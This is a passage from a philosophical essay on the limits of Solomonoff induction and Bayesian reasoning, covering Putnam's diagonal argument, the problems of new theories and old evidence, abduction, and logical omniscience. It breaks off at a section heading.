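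The semi-measures that come from these machines are the effective hypotheses of the previous section. They are also called semi-computable because a program can approach their values from below. *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) describes how to do this for the Solomonoff prior. We run all programs in parallel, and each time a program of L bits finishes printing the string x, we add 2⁻ᴸ to our estimate of the probability of x. The estimate never falls, and it converges to the true value. But we never know how close it is, because a program that hasn't printed x yet may still do so later.

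The Solomonoff prior is a universal member of this class, because it belongs to the class and the inequality behind the loss bound holds for every other member. So it seems to satisfy both of Putnam's conditions once "computable" is weakened to "semi-computable". Sterkenburg points out that mathematicians have used the same device elsewhere. Per Martin-Löf, for example, used it in 1966 to define randomness by a single universal test.

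### Why the forecasts fall outside the class

The prior's forecasts are ratios of the form M(x1)/M(x), so the estimate of a forecast can fall when the estimate of M(x) rises. For example, if the estimate of M(x) rises from 0.10 to 0.15 while the estimate of M(x1) stays at 0.06, the estimated forecast falls from 0.6 to 0.4.

Leike and Hutter proved that no program can approach all the forecasts from below, and Sterkenburg later gave a simpler proof using Putnam's original construction. Suppose some program could. Its rising estimates would eventually exceed 1/2 whenever the actual forecast did, and Putnam's opposing program needs no other information about the predictor. The opposing program tries longer and longer runs of 0s until it finds one after which the predictor gives another 0 a probability above 1/2. Such a run must exist, because "all 0s" is a computable pattern and the predictor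 learns every such pattern. The opposing program prints that run followed by a 1, then repeats the search by adding more 0s to what it has printed. The resulting sequence is computable, yet the predictor gives each of its infinitely many 1s a probability below 1/2. This contradicts the guarantee that the predictor learns every computable pattern.

The forecasts are only limit computable, which means that a program can produce estimates that eventually settle on the right value. The estimates can rise and fall first, and the program's output never indicates that they have settled.

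| Level | What a program can provide | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Computable | The value, to any precision requested | Laplace's rule |
| Semi-computable | Estimates that only rise towards the value, with an unknown error | The Solomonoff prior of a string |
| Limit computable | Estimates that settle on the value eventually, after rising and falling | The Solomonoff predictor's forecasts |

Leike and Hutter compare a limit-computable forecast to the output of an "anytime algorithm", which gives a preliminary answer whenever it is interrupted. They consider limit computability the minimum requirement for an ideal, because an ordinary computer can't approach anything at a higher level.

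Recovering the missing probability doesn't make the forecasts computable. We can rescale them so that the probabilities of the two continuations sum to one, but according to *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, the rescaled forecasts are still only limit computable. We can also remove the contribution of programs that stop printing, but Leike and Hutter proved that on some universal machines the resulting prior is not even limit computable.

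Sterkenburg considers how someone would use a limit-computable predictor. A forecaster who has to announce a probability by a deadline can't wait for the predictor's estimates to settle, so they need a rule for when to stop. If a program can follow the rule (for example, "stop after a trillion steps"), the announced forecasts are computable, and Putnam's proof applies to them. If no program can follow it, using the predictor requires something no program can do, and it is misleading to call the predictor usable in practice.

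Allowing every limit-computable predictor as a possible method doesn't yield a universal one, because the diagonal argument works there too. An oracle, a hypothetical device that correctly determines whether any program will ever finish, would let us calculate the forecasts of any limit-computable predictor and print the sequence that always goes against them. That sequence is limit computable, so some other predictor in the class forecasts it perfectly. The same argument, with a stronger oracle each time, rules out a universal predictor at every higher level, and Sterkenburg concludes that "Putnam's argument stands."

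Defenders could call the Solomonoff predictor the best compromise, since it learns every computable pattern and is fairly close to computable. Sterkenburg replies that one could equally describe it as failing in both respects. If we are willing to give up computability, the plain mixture over computable measures seems preferable. Its probabilities for the next symbol sum to one, and it assumes that a computable process produces the data, which is easier to interpret than an assumption about machines that may stop producing output.

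### How complex a powerful predictor must be

No computable predictor learns every computable pattern, and Legg (2006), in *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?*, proved that no short, general program learns even every pattern simple enough to matter. He counts a predictor as having learned a sequence if it makes only finitely many mistakes on it, and he allows it unlimited data and computing time.

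He starts from the size of Putnam's opposing program, which is only slightly longer than the predictor because it consists of the predictor plus a short instruction to print the opposite symbol. Every predictor therefore fails on some sequence that is at most slightly more complex than the predictor itself. So a predictor that learns every sequence of complexity up to n bits must have a complexity of at least about n bits. For example, ignoring a fixed constant, a 1,000-bit program can't learn every sequence that 2,000-bit programs print.

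Legg also showed that predictors close to this minimum size exist. Let h be the number of programs of at most n bits that never stop printing. The predictor stores h, runs all programs of at most n bits in parallel, and waits until h of them have printed enough symbols. It then uses one that agrees with the data to predict the next symbol. Storing h takes about n + 2 log₂ n bits, so for n = 1,000 the whole predictor needs about 1,021 bits, plus a constant. No program could calculate h for every n. If one could, a predictor would need to store only n, which takes far fewer than n bits, so it would be smaller than the theorem allows.

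Allowing the predictor to make random guesses doesn't help, because the opposing program can simulate it closely enough to estimate which symbol it is less likely to guess, and print that one. The problem also remains when computing time is limited. Reversing one symbol takes little computation, so the opposing program needs little more time than the predictor, and a fast predictor fails on a sequence that is quick to produce.

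Legg concludes that powerful prediction algorithms exist but are necessarily complex. He adds that beyond a moderate level of complexity, Gödel's incompleteness theorems limit what mathematicians can prove about these algorithms. This is evidence against the idea that a short formula could be a complete design for intelligence.

However, the theorem is about learning every sequence up to some complexity, and a simple predictor can learn many sequences far more complex than itself. A program that always predicts 0 is eventually always right on a sequence that begins with a billion random digits and continues with 0s. A slightly better program can learn any repeating pattern, however long the repeating block is. So the theorem doesn't rule out a short learning program that acquires most of what it needs from data. It shows only that the program will never learn some equally simple sequences,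 and it doesn't show whether anything in the world produces them.

### Treating the predictor as an ideal

Solomonoff knew that his predictor was uncomputable and proposed it as "a kind of 'gold standard'" against which to measure real systems. One can approximate it by limiting the calculation, for example to programs of up to 30 bits, each run for a million steps. As the limits rise, the results approach those of the original definition. People who train neural networks to imitate the predictor have a similar aim.

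Sterkenburg compares this defence with ideal epistemology, which studies standards of rationality that no real person could meet. The philosopher Jennifer Carr has argued that such standards can still be worth approximating. For example, nobody can check all their beliefs for logical consistency, but someone who finds a contradiction and removes it has usually improved their beliefs. If we keep consistency as a standard even though people fall short of it, it seems unfair to reject the ideal predictor because computers fall short of it.

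Sterkenburg doubts that the ideal gives engineers any comparable guidance. He also thinks that describing their methods as approximations of the ideal is almost uninformative. Any computable method, even one that always forecasts 1/2, counts as an approximation for some choice of universal machine and limits, because one can design the machine to run only that method within those limits.

Solomonoff induction is also of little use as advice. It doesn't specify which of the infinitely many Solomonoff predictors to approximate, since that depends on the choice of machine, and it doesn't establish which approximations will do better within any period that matters. The ideal was attractive because it learns every computable pattern, but no computable approximation does. Sterkenburg thinks the advice amounts to including as many hypotheses as possible in one's prior, and asks, "did we need all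 this math for that?" Adding that simple hypotheses should get more weight doesn't help until someone specifies the code used to measure simplicity.

The charge seems slightly too strong, because an engineer can use the loss bound to work out what a new hypothesis offers and how much adding it weakens the bound for the others. But an engineer with limited computing power mainly needs to decide which hypotheses to include first, and the ideal doesn't help with that because it includes them all. The comparison with consistency also fails here, because we can see that removing a contradiction is an improvement without first choosing anything like a universal machine.

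### Approximations that never agree

The two best-known objections to Solomonoff's approach are that the choice of universal machine is arbitrary and that no one can calculate the forecasts. Defenders' standard reply to the first is that all the Solomonoff predictors come to agree if a computable process produces the data. Their standard reply to the second is that we can use computable approximations. In 2023 the philosopher Sven Neth argued that they can't give both replies, because two computable approximations need not come to agree, a point Sterkenburg also makes.

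The predictors built from Laplace's rule show how this can happen. One uses the rule alone, and the other gives half its prior weight to the hypothesis that the symbols alternate, starting with 0. On a suitable machine, each counts as an approximation of the ideal. If a device prints 0, 1, 0, 1 for ever, the probability that the second predictor gives to the correct next symbol soon approaches 1, while the first predictor's stays close to 1/2. Their forecasts never agree, even though both predictors receive the same data from a very simple computable source.

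The appeal to long-run agreement applies only to predictors that nobody can use. Defenders of ideal Bayesian induction who rely on approximations therefore have to justify their choice of machine and approximation method without assuming that more data will make those choices harmless.

Accepting only approximations that treat the same sequences as possible would avoid the dilemma, since these do come to agree, but the approach would lose its appeal, which was that it assumed nothing about the data beyond computability. Every computable predictor gives zero probability to some infinite computable sequence, namely the one whose next term is always the one the predictor considers least likely. The accepted approximations would therefore all have to rule out the same computable patterns from the start.

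A defender might also say that the approximations are only calculating aids, and that a scientist's real probabilities are those of the uncomputable predictor, just as someone can believe in the exact value of π while calculating with 3.14. But programs can calculate π to any precision, and no program can do this for the predictor's forecasts. Also, if nothing a scientist or machine ever did depended on more than a computable approximation, it is hard to see what would make the predictor's exact probabilities theirs, rather than slightly different ones.

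The dilemma is only a minor problem for people who treat the prior as a set of personal assumptions, because they never expected everyone to agree. It also doesn't show that approximations perform badly. Two of them might both do well on all the data anyone ever collects, though nothing guarantees this.

### Does the proof count against machines?

Putnam's proof applies to anything whose forecasts a program could calculate from the data, whether or not it is a machine. Many readers have nonetheless understood it as an argument against completely automating the scientific method. *Sterkenburg argues universal method of prediction is impossible*, a 2018 news item from CWI, the Dutch research institute where Sterkenburg worked, presented it that way.

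Suppose a person's next guess is a computable function of the symbols they have seen. Then some program calculates the same guesses and prints the opposite, so the person is wrong every time. Noticing the errors and reversing their guesses doesn't help, because the program calculates their final guess, including any reversal. In practice nobody could write such a program, since it would have to contain a complete model of the person. That protects people from an opponent, but it doesn't mean they can learn every pattern.

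The child who spots the alternating sequence predicts it better than Laplace's rule does because the child considers a wider range of hypotheses. A machine can also consider a wider range. For example, a predictor that averages over laws of finite span detects the alternation too, and it needs no insight into its own failures to do this.

One can avoid this conclusion by supposing that human reasoning is not computable. Putnam later used Gödel's theorems to argue against computational descriptions of the mind, but his 1963 proof doesn't support this view. It shows that no computable method can learn every computable pattern, and nobody has shown that people can. Putnam's claim that our methods would discover any such pattern is plausible for primes and alternating symbols, but much less so for a sequence whose shortest program has a trillion bits.

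Putnam's proof shows that the ideal predictor can't be a machine, and that any computable approximation loses the guarantee of learning every computable pattern. It does not refute the claim that ideal induction would be enough for general intelligence. A machine could also fall well short of the ideal and still learn everything that people can learn.

### Putnam's way out for science

Putnam believed that science could do what Carnap's methods could not. He described a different kind of method, which he called the hypothetico-deductive method, and thought it satisfied both conditions. He was anticipating the defense that Carnap's methods can't be faulted for failing to learn every computable pattern, since no computable method learns them all.

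In this method, people propose hypotheses over time, and at each stage the scientist predicts with the earliest one that the data have not refuted. If the first proposal is "all 0" and the second is "alternate, starting with 0", the scientist switches to the second after seeing the data 0, 1. If the true pattern is computable and somebody proposes it, the scientist will eventually adopt it and never give it up, because only finitely many proposals came before it and the data will refute each of those that makes a false prediction.

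The rule is simple enough for a program to follow, but its success depends on which theories people propose. Putnam wanted this dependence because he thought scientists need theories to make predictions. He also knew it was essential. If forecasts depended only on past observations, he wrote, then either no one could calculate them or there would be some law the method could never learn.

Kevin Kelly, Cory Juhl and Clark Glymour objected in 1994 that this comparison is unfair. No program can generate proposals that include every computable pattern, because the program and Putnam's rule together would be a computable method that learns them all, which Putnam proved impossible. So Putnam's scientist receives uncomputable help from outside, and Kelly, Juhl and Glymour asked why Carnap's methods should not have the same help.

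They also suggested a more charitable reading, that Putnam was recommending a general plan for building methods rather than any one method. For each computable pattern, one can follow the plan with a computable list of proposals that includes the pattern, and the resulting method will learn it. They were not convinced by this reading, since it would be strange to recommend the plan while dismissing every method that follows it as inadequate. Sterkenburg objects more simply that the Bayesian approach is exactly this kind of plan. For any computable pattern, one can choose a computable hypothesis class that includes it, and the mixture over that class will learn it. Putnam's scientist prefers proposals near the front of the list, and a Bayesian can do the same by giving them larger prior weights. A machine could also receive new proposals from people, as the scientist does.

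Putnam's comparison therefore doesn't show that science escapes a limit that applies to Bayesian prediction. It does draw attention to where hypotheses come from, which the rule for choosing among them doesn't explain. If scientists come up with hypotheses by a computable process, then science as a whole, like any other computable method, fails on some sequence. If the process isn't computable, scientists may be able to learn patterns that no given machine can, but it is hard to think of any observation that would establish this, since some program could have produced any finite record of past proposals.

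## Inventing hypotheses and concepts

Conditioning can only move probability among hypotheses that are already on a reasoner's list. Scientists also add new hypotheses, and a theory of intelligence has to explain how.

The point where Mercury comes closest to the sun moves slowly around the sun, about 43 seconds of arc per century further than Newton's theory predicts. In 1914, an astronomer could have explained the difference by an unseen planet pulling on Mercury, a small correction to Newton's law, or a mistake in the calculations. None of these explanations included the equations of general relativity, which Albert Einstein published in November 1915. An astronomer who had conditioned perfectly on the evidence since 1850 would have grown more confident in whichever explanation did best, but conditioning could not have produced Einstein's equations.

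### The unlisted remainder

The obvious precaution is to reserve some probability for "none of the above". The difficulty is in working out what that option predicts. Glymour (1980), in *Why I Am Not a Bayesian*, writes out the probability of a piece of evidence e when the listed theories are T₁ to Tₖ:

P(e) = P(T₁)P(e | T₁) + … + P(Tₖ)P(e | Tₖ) + P(none)P(e | none)

We divide by P(e) to find the new probability of any theory, so we need the last term. But nobody can say how probable 43 seconds of arc is if the true theory is one nobody has thought of. General relativity makes it very probable, and countless other unlisted theories make it very improbable.

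*New Theory about Old Evidence* (Wenmackers and Romeijn, 2016) gives an example that is easier to calculate. A food inspector tests five restaurant dishes for salmonella. She assumes that each dish has a 1% chance of infection if the kitchen follows the rules and a 20% chance if it doesn't. All five tests are positive, which has a probability of one in ten billion if the kitchen follows the rules and about one in 3,000 if it doesn't. If she thought the two equally likely beforehand, she should now consider it about three million times as probable that the kitchen breaks the rules as that it follows them. But the result is so unlikely either way that she starts to wonder whether her test strips are contaminated, which would make every test positive.

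Suppose that, before thinking of the strips, she had reserved 10% for unlisted explanations and split the rest equally. If the probability of five positives under those unlisted explanations is 1 in 32, the probability of a dirty kitchen ends up at about 4%. If it is 1 in 100,000, a dirty kitchen ends up at about 99%. Nothing she knows determines which figure to use. She can still say that a dirty kitchen is far more probable than a clean one, because the unknown term cancels when she compares two listed hypotheses.

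### Old evidence

Glymour is better known for a related problem. Scientists often argue for a new theory from facts that everyone already knows. Copernicus relied on observations made over many centuries, Newton on Kepler's laws, and Einstein on Mercury's orbit. Suppose a theory T implies some evidence e that we are already certain of. Then P(e) = 1 and P(e | T) = 1, so

P(T | e) = P(T) × P(e | T) / P(e) = P(T).

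By this calculation, Mercury's orbit gave general relativity no support. Yet physicists found the argument very persuasive, and Glymour suspects that the British would not have mounted their 1919 eclipse expedition without it.

Using the probability that e had before anyone knew it works for a coin, because we know what probability two heads and a tail had before the tosses. It doesn't work for Mercury's anomaly, because astronomers became convinced of it gradually, and there is no single earlier date whose probability we should use. Urbain Le Verrier calculated the anomaly in the middle of the nineteenth century, and Simon Newcomb got a substantially higher figure around 1890. Both cut short an infinite series without proving that it converged, so the anomaly might have been a mathematical error. Eric Doolittle removed that doubt in 1912 by getting almost the same figure as Newcomb with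 a different method. Any reconstruction of P(e) also has to include the unlisted remainder, and Glymour shows that dropping that term makes the probabilities inconsistent.

Bayesians disagree about how serious this problem is. Bayesian Spectacles' *The Problem of Old Evidence* quotes the philosophers Jan Sprenger and Stephan Hartmann, who call it "one of the most troubling and persistent challenges" for Bayesian accounts of confirmation. In *Bayesians Can Learn from Old Data*, Jefferys says that Glymour made an elementary error. Daniel Garber proposed that physicists learned a new logical fact in 1915, that general relativity implies the anomaly. His proposal requires a reasoner that doesn't already know everything its theories imply. Howson rejects Garber's approach and thinks ordinary Bayesian theory has a straightforward solution.

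Much of the difficulty disappears if we compare theories by the probability each gives to the evidence, ignoring that we have already seen it. General relativity gave Mercury's observed orbit a far higher probability than Newton's theory did without an extra planet. But the comparison needs a prior for general relativity, and in 1914 there was none. Wenmackers and Romeijn therefore treat new theories as the more basic problem. They point out that even an answer like Garber's assumes the reasoner already gives the new theory a probability.

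### Keeping a place for theories to come

The philosopher Abner Shimony suggested in 1970 that a Bayesian should always include a catch-all hypothesis, meaning "something not yet listed". When someone proposes a new theory, it takes its probability from the catch-all. Aronowitz's *The Problem of New Theories* illustrates what this achieves with an example. You find pears in the fridge and wonder whether your roommate went shopping. Then you notice that the pears still have leaves and no stickers, and realize that your friend Nina, who grows pears, may have visited. If you had considered only that your roommate shopped or that nobody did, Nina's visit would fall outside your possibilities. Including "something else" would have covered her visit, so you would only need to divide that existing possibility.

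Wenmackers and Romeijn developed the catch-all into what they call open-minded Bayesianism, which has three versions. In the "vocal" version, the catch-all's prior and likelihood are symbols without numerical values. These symbols appear in every other probability, so a reasoner can compare her hypotheses but can't give any of them a numerical probability. The "silent" version drops the symbols and makes every probability conditional on the truth being among the listed hypotheses. This restores the numbers, but the reasoner can give a new hypothesis any probability, even one that ignores the evidence so far. Wenmackers and Romeijn prefer a hybrid, in which the reasoner uses the silent version until a new hypothesis comes up. She then gives it the prior it would have had at the start and recalculates everything using the old evidence.

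If the inspector gives contaminated strips the same prior as a dirty kitchen, they end up 3,125 times as probable. If she gives them a thousandth of that prior, they are still about three times as probable, but if she gives them a hundred-thousandth, the dirty kitchen is 32 times as probable. She may know how often strips are contaminated and can base her prior on that. A physicist in 1915 had no comparable record for theories of curved spacetime, and open-minded Bayesianism doesn't specify what prior to give them.

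All three versions keep the ratios among the old hypotheses fixed when a new one arrives. Katie Steele and H. Orri Stefánsson object that a new idea can reasonably change these ratios. If your roommate only ever shops at a supermarket, thinking of farm pears should make you doubt that she bought these pears, even before you think of Nina. Their proposal lets any ratio change. Aronowitz remarks that this leaves so much freedom that it is hard to see what could count against the proposal.

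Adding hypotheses can also break the guarantee that forecasts become correct once the truth is on the list. Sterkenburg and de Heide (2021) prove in *On the Truth-Convergence of Open-Minded Bayesianism* that this can happen in all the versions. Suppose a reasoner watching a fair coin already has the right hypothesis. After 20 tosses, someone proposes that this exact sequence was bound to happen and that the next toss will very probably be heads. The proposal gives the past tosses a probability of 1, while the fair coin gives them about one in a million. Even if the proposal's prior is only a thousandth of the fair coin's, it ends up about a thousand times as probable. Later tosses will refute it or gradually lower its probability, but someone can then propose another like it. If the gaps between proposals are long enough, the forecasts go wrong again and again, even though each new proposal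 gets a smaller prior than the last.

Sterkenburg and de Heide repair this by giving a new hypothesis no credit for fitting old data. They treat it as if it had assigned the past data the same probability that the reasoner did, and they limit the total prior available for new hypotheses. The next-symbol forecasts then converge again once someone proposes the true hypothesis. However, a physicist who followed this rule in 1915 could not use conditioning to count Mercury's orbit as evidence for general relativity. The rule guards against theories made to fit the data, but it also discounts the kind of argument Glymour wanted to explain.

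All these proposals start once the reasoner has been given a new hypothesis. Sterkenburg and de Heide say they are not concerned with how people come up with hypotheses or when they should look for them.

### The reply that nothing need be invented

Advocates of universal induction think the problem comes from using short lists of hypotheses. The Solomonoff prior gives positive weight to every computable hypothesis. A program that solves Einstein's equations numerically can predict where Mercury will be, so it already had some weight in 1850. The ideal predictor would have been adjusting that weight with every observation of Mercury, and would have gained no new hypothesis when Einstein published the equations in 1915.

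This reply also deals with the problems of old evidence and the catch-all. Every hypothesis has been on the list from the start, so each gains or loses weight when the evidence first comes in, and nothing needs to be recalculated later. If a computable process produces the data, there is also no unlisted remainder with an unknown likelihood. Wenmackers and Romeijn mention in a footnote that the set of all computable hypotheses could be a basis for their theory, and credit the idea to Solomonoff.

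Glymour anticipated a version of this reply. He granted that an ideal Bayesian would never meet a new theory, but thought this beside the point because Bayesian confirmation theory is meant to explain how actual scientists argue. His answer is good if the question is whether Bayesianism describes science. It is weaker against the sufficiency claim, which concerns an ideal reasoner that already has every computable theory and so has nothing to invent.

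The reply doesn't apply to any reasoner that has to find its hypotheses. There are 2¹⁰⁰ strings of 100 bits, and a computer checking a billion billion of them every second would need about 40,000 years to test them all. A useful program for general relativity would surely be longer than 100 bits, and each extra bit doubles the time. The search could follow the Solomonoff prior and try short programs first, but it would still have to test an enormous number of useless programs before reaching one for general relativity. Einstein found the theory in about eight years by starting from the physical principle that a person in free fall doesn't feel their own weight, and looking for mathematics that fitted it.

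In the essay *Einstein's Arrogance*, Yudkowsky argues that Einstein was right to be confident in general relativity before the eclipse observations. Just bringing one of a million equally probable theories to even odds takes about 20 bits of evidence. Yudkowsky reasons that if Einstein had enough evidence to pick general relativity out of a vast space of possibilities, he probably had enough to be nearly certain of it.

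This argument assumes that the theory was chosen using evidence. People also reach theories by analogy, taste and luck, and a theory reached in these ways may be wrong. In 1845, the physicist George Stokes proposed that moving bodies drag along the medium that carries light. He chose this specific theory from many possible ones because it fitted what people knew, so the same argument would have entitled him to great confidence. In 1851, Hippolyte Fizeau measured the speed of light in moving water and found that the water did not carry the light along at the water's full speed. Yudkowsky's calculation is useful for estimating how much evidence a reliable search must use, but it doesn't provide a method of searching.

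### Whether a good predictor contains an explanation

A machine could find a program that predicted Mercury's position perfectly and still might not have found what Einstein found. Glymour thinks that theories have explanatory power that lists of their consequences lack. Yet a theory can never be more probable than the full set of its observable consequences, because whenever the theory is true, they are too. A reasoner who cared only about probability would therefore have no reason to believe the theory in addition to its consequences. As Aronowitz summarizes the objection, a Bayesian treats relativity and a complete table of its consequences as the same thing, which a scientist can't do.

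A defender of Solomonoff's approach has a partial answer. The table would be endless, so a finite program could produce it only by using a rule to generate the entries, and the equations are such a rule. A predictor that favours short programs therefore gives more weight to the theory than to any long list of separate facts. The preference for brevity might also produce something like concepts, because a program that predicts planets, tides and falling apples can be shorter if it uses a single quantity that functions as mass in all three.

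Two programs that always make the same predictions fit any data equally well, even if they work differently. The ideal predictor averages over all its programs, so it has no single set of concepts. Rathmanner and Hutter think decisions depend only on predictions, and they say people find models satisfying because they like to understand what is happening. Negarestani objects in the Glass Bead essay that a formal measure of program length leaves out the theoretical context that makes simplicity useful. For example, physicists call general relativity simple because it follows from a few principles, although its predictions are much harder to calculate than Newton's.

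An explanation is better judged by what someone can do with it than by whether it feels satisfying. A physicist who understands why Mercury's orbit shifts can say what would happen near a heavier star, which experiment would reveal an error in the theory, and which assumption to give up if the experiment contradicted the theory. An ideal predictor could also say what would happen near a heavier star if its data were varied enough. It could name the experiment and the assumption if its data included physicists discussing such questions, because predicting what a good physicist writes next requires getting the physics right. If it had seen only the positions of planets, its guarantees would not ensure that it produced an explanation a person could use. Researchers have begun testing what real networks recover in such cases.

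### Conjecture and criticism

Karl Popper rejected the idea that science starts from data and works towards theories. In *Realism and the Aim of Science*, he says that "we never draw inductive inferences" (quoted in the online post *Li and Vitanyi's bad scholarship*). On his view, a guess that survives attempts to refute it has resisted criticism so far, but it hasn't become probable.

David Deutsch builds on this in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011). He thinks knowledge consists of good explanations, which are hard to vary while still accounting for what they explain. The ancient Greeks explained winter by the sadness of a goddess whose daughter had gone to the underworld. The story would account for winter just as well with a different goddess, or with anger instead of sadness. The modern explanation is that the earth's axis is tilted, and assuming a different tilt would change the predicted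 seasons everywhere on earth. In Deutsch's view, no procedure for weighing existing theories could create such an explanation, so a purely inductive machine would lack the ability that matters most.

A popular version of this objection, on the podcast site Naval, is that Bayesian methods suit finite sets of known possibilities, while science rarely has more than one viable theory to weigh. The claim about science may be true of published theories of gravity, but the food inspector had three possibilities to weigh within minutes, and doctors making a diagnosis also have several.

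Bayesians can accept much of what Popper and Deutsch say. They don't claim that data produce theories, and conditioning serves much of the purpose of refutation by lowering the weight of theories that predict badly. It also penalizes explanations that are easy to vary, because a story that would fit any pattern of seasons can't give a high probability to the actual one. Their main disagreement with Popper and Deutsch is over whether evidence ever makes a theory's untested predictions more probable.

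In 1983, Popper and the philosopher David Miller published an argument in *Nature* that evidence never supports the part of a hypothesis that goes beyond it. Given some evidence E, any hypothesis H is logically equivalent to the combination of two statements, "H or E" and "if E, then H". The first follows from E alone, so whatever H claims beyond E must be in the second. But learning E can never make the second statement more probable. That statement is false only when E is true and H is false, so the cases that learning E rules out are all cases in which it is true.

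Two draws from the urn show that the arithmetic is correct. Let E be "the first ball is white" and H be "both balls are white". We use Laplace's prior, under which every proportion of white balls is equally likely.

| Statement | Probability at the start | After a white first ball |
|---|---|---|
| Both balls are white | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| If the first is white, both are | 5/6 | 2/3 |
| The second ball is white | 1/2 | 2/3 |

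The probability in the middle row falls, as Popper and Miller said it must. Bayesians usually answer that the part of "both are white" that goes beyond the evidence is "the second is white", not the statement in the middle row, and the probability that the second is white rises. Popper and Miller would reply that "the second is white" overlaps with the evidence, since both imply that at least one ball is white. But almost any two statements overlap in that sense, and someone betting on the second ball has no reason to care. The argument depends on an odd definition of "going beyond" and doesn't show that past data can't support a forecast. It also doesn't address whether Laplace's prior is justified, which is Hume's question again.

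Popper's account, like the Bayesian one, doesn't explain where new hypotheses come from. He thought logic couldn't help explain how a new idea occurs to someone, and he left that question to psychology. Conjecture and criticism is a good description of what scientists do, but an engineer building a machine to do the same would still need a way to produce conjectures worth criticizing.

### Abduction

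Peirce treated abduction as a distinct kind of inference, and in his 1903 Harvard lectures he described its pattern. We observe a surprising fact. If a certain hypothesis were true, the fact would be a matter of course. So there is reason to suspect that the hypothesis is true. The inspector's reasoning about the strips follows this pattern. Five positive tests are surprising, but they would be a matter of course if the strips were contaminated, so she suspects contamination.

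In *The Myth of Artificial Intelligence* (2021), the computer scientist Erik Larson bases his case against current AI on Peirce's distinction. He argues that deduction, induction and abduction can't be reduced to one another, and that ordinary understanding depends constantly on abduction. Machine learning is inductive, and nobody knows how to program abduction in general, so he concludes that more data and faster computers won't by themselves lead to general intelligence.

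Bayesians reply that abduction is conditioning plus a search for hypotheses. In their terms, a surprising fact has a low P(e), and a hypothesis that makes it a matter of course has a high P(e | H). Bayes' rule multiplies the hypothesis's prior by P(e | H) / P(e), so a hypothesis becomes much more probable when it predicts a surprising fact. This improves on Peirce's pattern by taking the prior into account. Invisible burglars who infected all the dishes would also make five positive tests a matter of course, but the inspector rightly ignores that hypothesis because its prior is so low.

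The reply explains why the inspector should take the idea about the strips seriously once she has it. It doesn't explain how she came to have it, but neither does Peirce's pattern, since the hypothesis already appears in the pattern's second step. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt made this criticism of Peirce in 1958. So Larson is right that a purely inductive machine lacks something, but it may lack a good search method rather than a third kind of logic. Nobody has a general method for finding hypotheses, but that doesn't show that no program could have one.

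Psychologists have proposed some partial methods. Aronowitz describes Susan Carey's theory that children build new concepts by extending ones they already have, such as their concepts of objects and other minds, to a new subject. They then correct the result as evidence comes in. Joshua Tenenbaum and colleagues suggest that people generate candidate theories using what they already know about the form theories tend to take, for example that the things in a new domain may form a tree. Their approach is Bayesian throughout, which supports the reply to Larson. But as Aronowitz notes, both accounts assume that the learner already has important knowledge. Others have studied how much random exploration a good search should include.

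A defender of the sufficiency claim could say that a machine can also learn how to search. A predictor could use the record of past hypotheses, and the problems that prompted them, to forecast what a scientist would propose next. This is promising, but the most probable proposal is seldom the best one. A predictor trained on everything physicists had written by 1914 would mostly forecast small repairs to existing theories, because that is mostly what physicists wrote. It might give something like Einstein's equations a very small probability. One could draw millions of proposals from it and check each against Mercury's orbit until one fits, but somebody would have to add that search to the predictor.

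## Deduction and limited computation

Checking a proposed theory against Mercury's orbit requires deducing what orbit the theory implies, which can take a person weeks. The ideal predictor spends no time on this deduction, because Bayesian theory assumes that a reasoner already knows everything that follows from its hypotheses.

### Logical omniscience

This assumption comes from the laws of probability. If A implies B, then A can't be more probable than B, because B is true whenever A is. In *Logical Induction*, Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016) apply this rule to the 87,653rd digit of π. Suppose the digit is a 7. This mathematical fact could not have been otherwise, so every statement, including "1 + 1 = 2", implies it. A reasoner who obeys the rule must therefore be at least as sure that the digit is a 7 as that 1 + 1 = 2. If the digit is anything else, the reasoner must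 give a 7 a probability of 0. Philosophers call this requirement logical omniscience.

Someone who hasn't calculated a particular digit of π would sensibly assign a probability of 1/10 to its being 7, since each digit appears about a tenth of the time in the calculated part of π. After running a program for a moment, they would change that probability to 0 or 1. An unseen coin toss is different, because no amount of calculation will reveal how the coin landed. Conditioning handles the coin well, but it can't account for the 1/10 or for the change after the calculation.

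The usual argument for obeying the laws of probability makes the problem worse. According to this argument, anyone who breaks them will accept a set of bets, known as a Dutch book, that must lose money. Suppose the digit is a 7, and someone who gives this a probability of 1/10 sells a ticket for 10 cents that pays $1 if the digit is a 7. A bookmaker who has calculated the digit can buy the ticket and make a certain 90-cent profit. To be safe from every such bookmaker, one would have to know every mathematical fact. Garber, in *Old Evidence and Logical Omniscience in Bayesian Confirmation Theory*, calls the resulting double standard between mathematical and empirical knowledge absurd. He thinks not knowing the smallest prime above a million is no more irrational than not knowing how many volumes the Library of Congress holds.

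The ideal predictor can be uncertain about a digit of π only because it is uncertain which program is producing the digits. After seeing only 3, 1 and 4, it still gives weight to many programs that print different digits next. It is never uncertain about what a particular program will print. Once nearly all its weight is on programs for π, it predicts the 87,653rd digit with near certainty, and the theory does not count the time needed to calculate it.

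A defender of the sufficiency claim can correctly reply that an ideal predictor, which knows every consequence of its hypotheses, has more ability than a mathematician. But the claim is also supposed to explain what general intelligence consists of, and much of what mathematicians, programmers and chess players do is work out the consequences of things they already know. A theory that assumes a reasoner already knows these consequences can't explain how people work them out.

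### Early repairs

The statistician I. J. Good wrote about the problem in 1950 and later suggested that probabilities could change through thought alone. Garber objects that this doesn't specify the size or direction of the change. Suppose a scientist gives a hypothesis h a probability of 0.4 and "h and e" a probability of 0.3. She then proves that h implies e, so the two probabilities must become equal. She could lower the probability of h to 0.3, raise the probability of "h and e" to 0.4, or raise both to 0.5, and Good's suggestion gives her no reason to choose one over the others.

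In 1967 the philosopher Ian Hacking proposed weakening the laws of probability for reasoners who don't know all of logic. Under his proposal, a person doesn't have to treat A as implying B until they have proved that it does. Garrabrant and colleagues point out that we still need to know what probabilities to use before we have a proof.

Garber's own solution treats "h implies e" as a single statement with no internal structure, like "it is raining". It can then have any probability, and a scientist who proves it can condition on it. He adds one rule: anyone certain of both h and "h implies e" must be certain of e. He proves that, apart from one trivial exception, this rule still allows every such statement to have a probability strictly between 0 and 1. In 1915, learning that general relativity implied Mercury's anomaly would have made the theory more probable for anyone who thought the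 implication was more likely if the theory was true than if it was false. Garber says he could not find an illuminating general account of when that belief is reasonable.

He acknowledges the limits of his method by comparing it to a hand-held calculator, into which a scientist enters only the statements that matter for the problem at hand. The method covers what a scientist should do with a proof once she has one. It can't use the content of a statement to estimate whether a proof exists, because it treats the statement as having no parts.

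### Prices on mathematical statements

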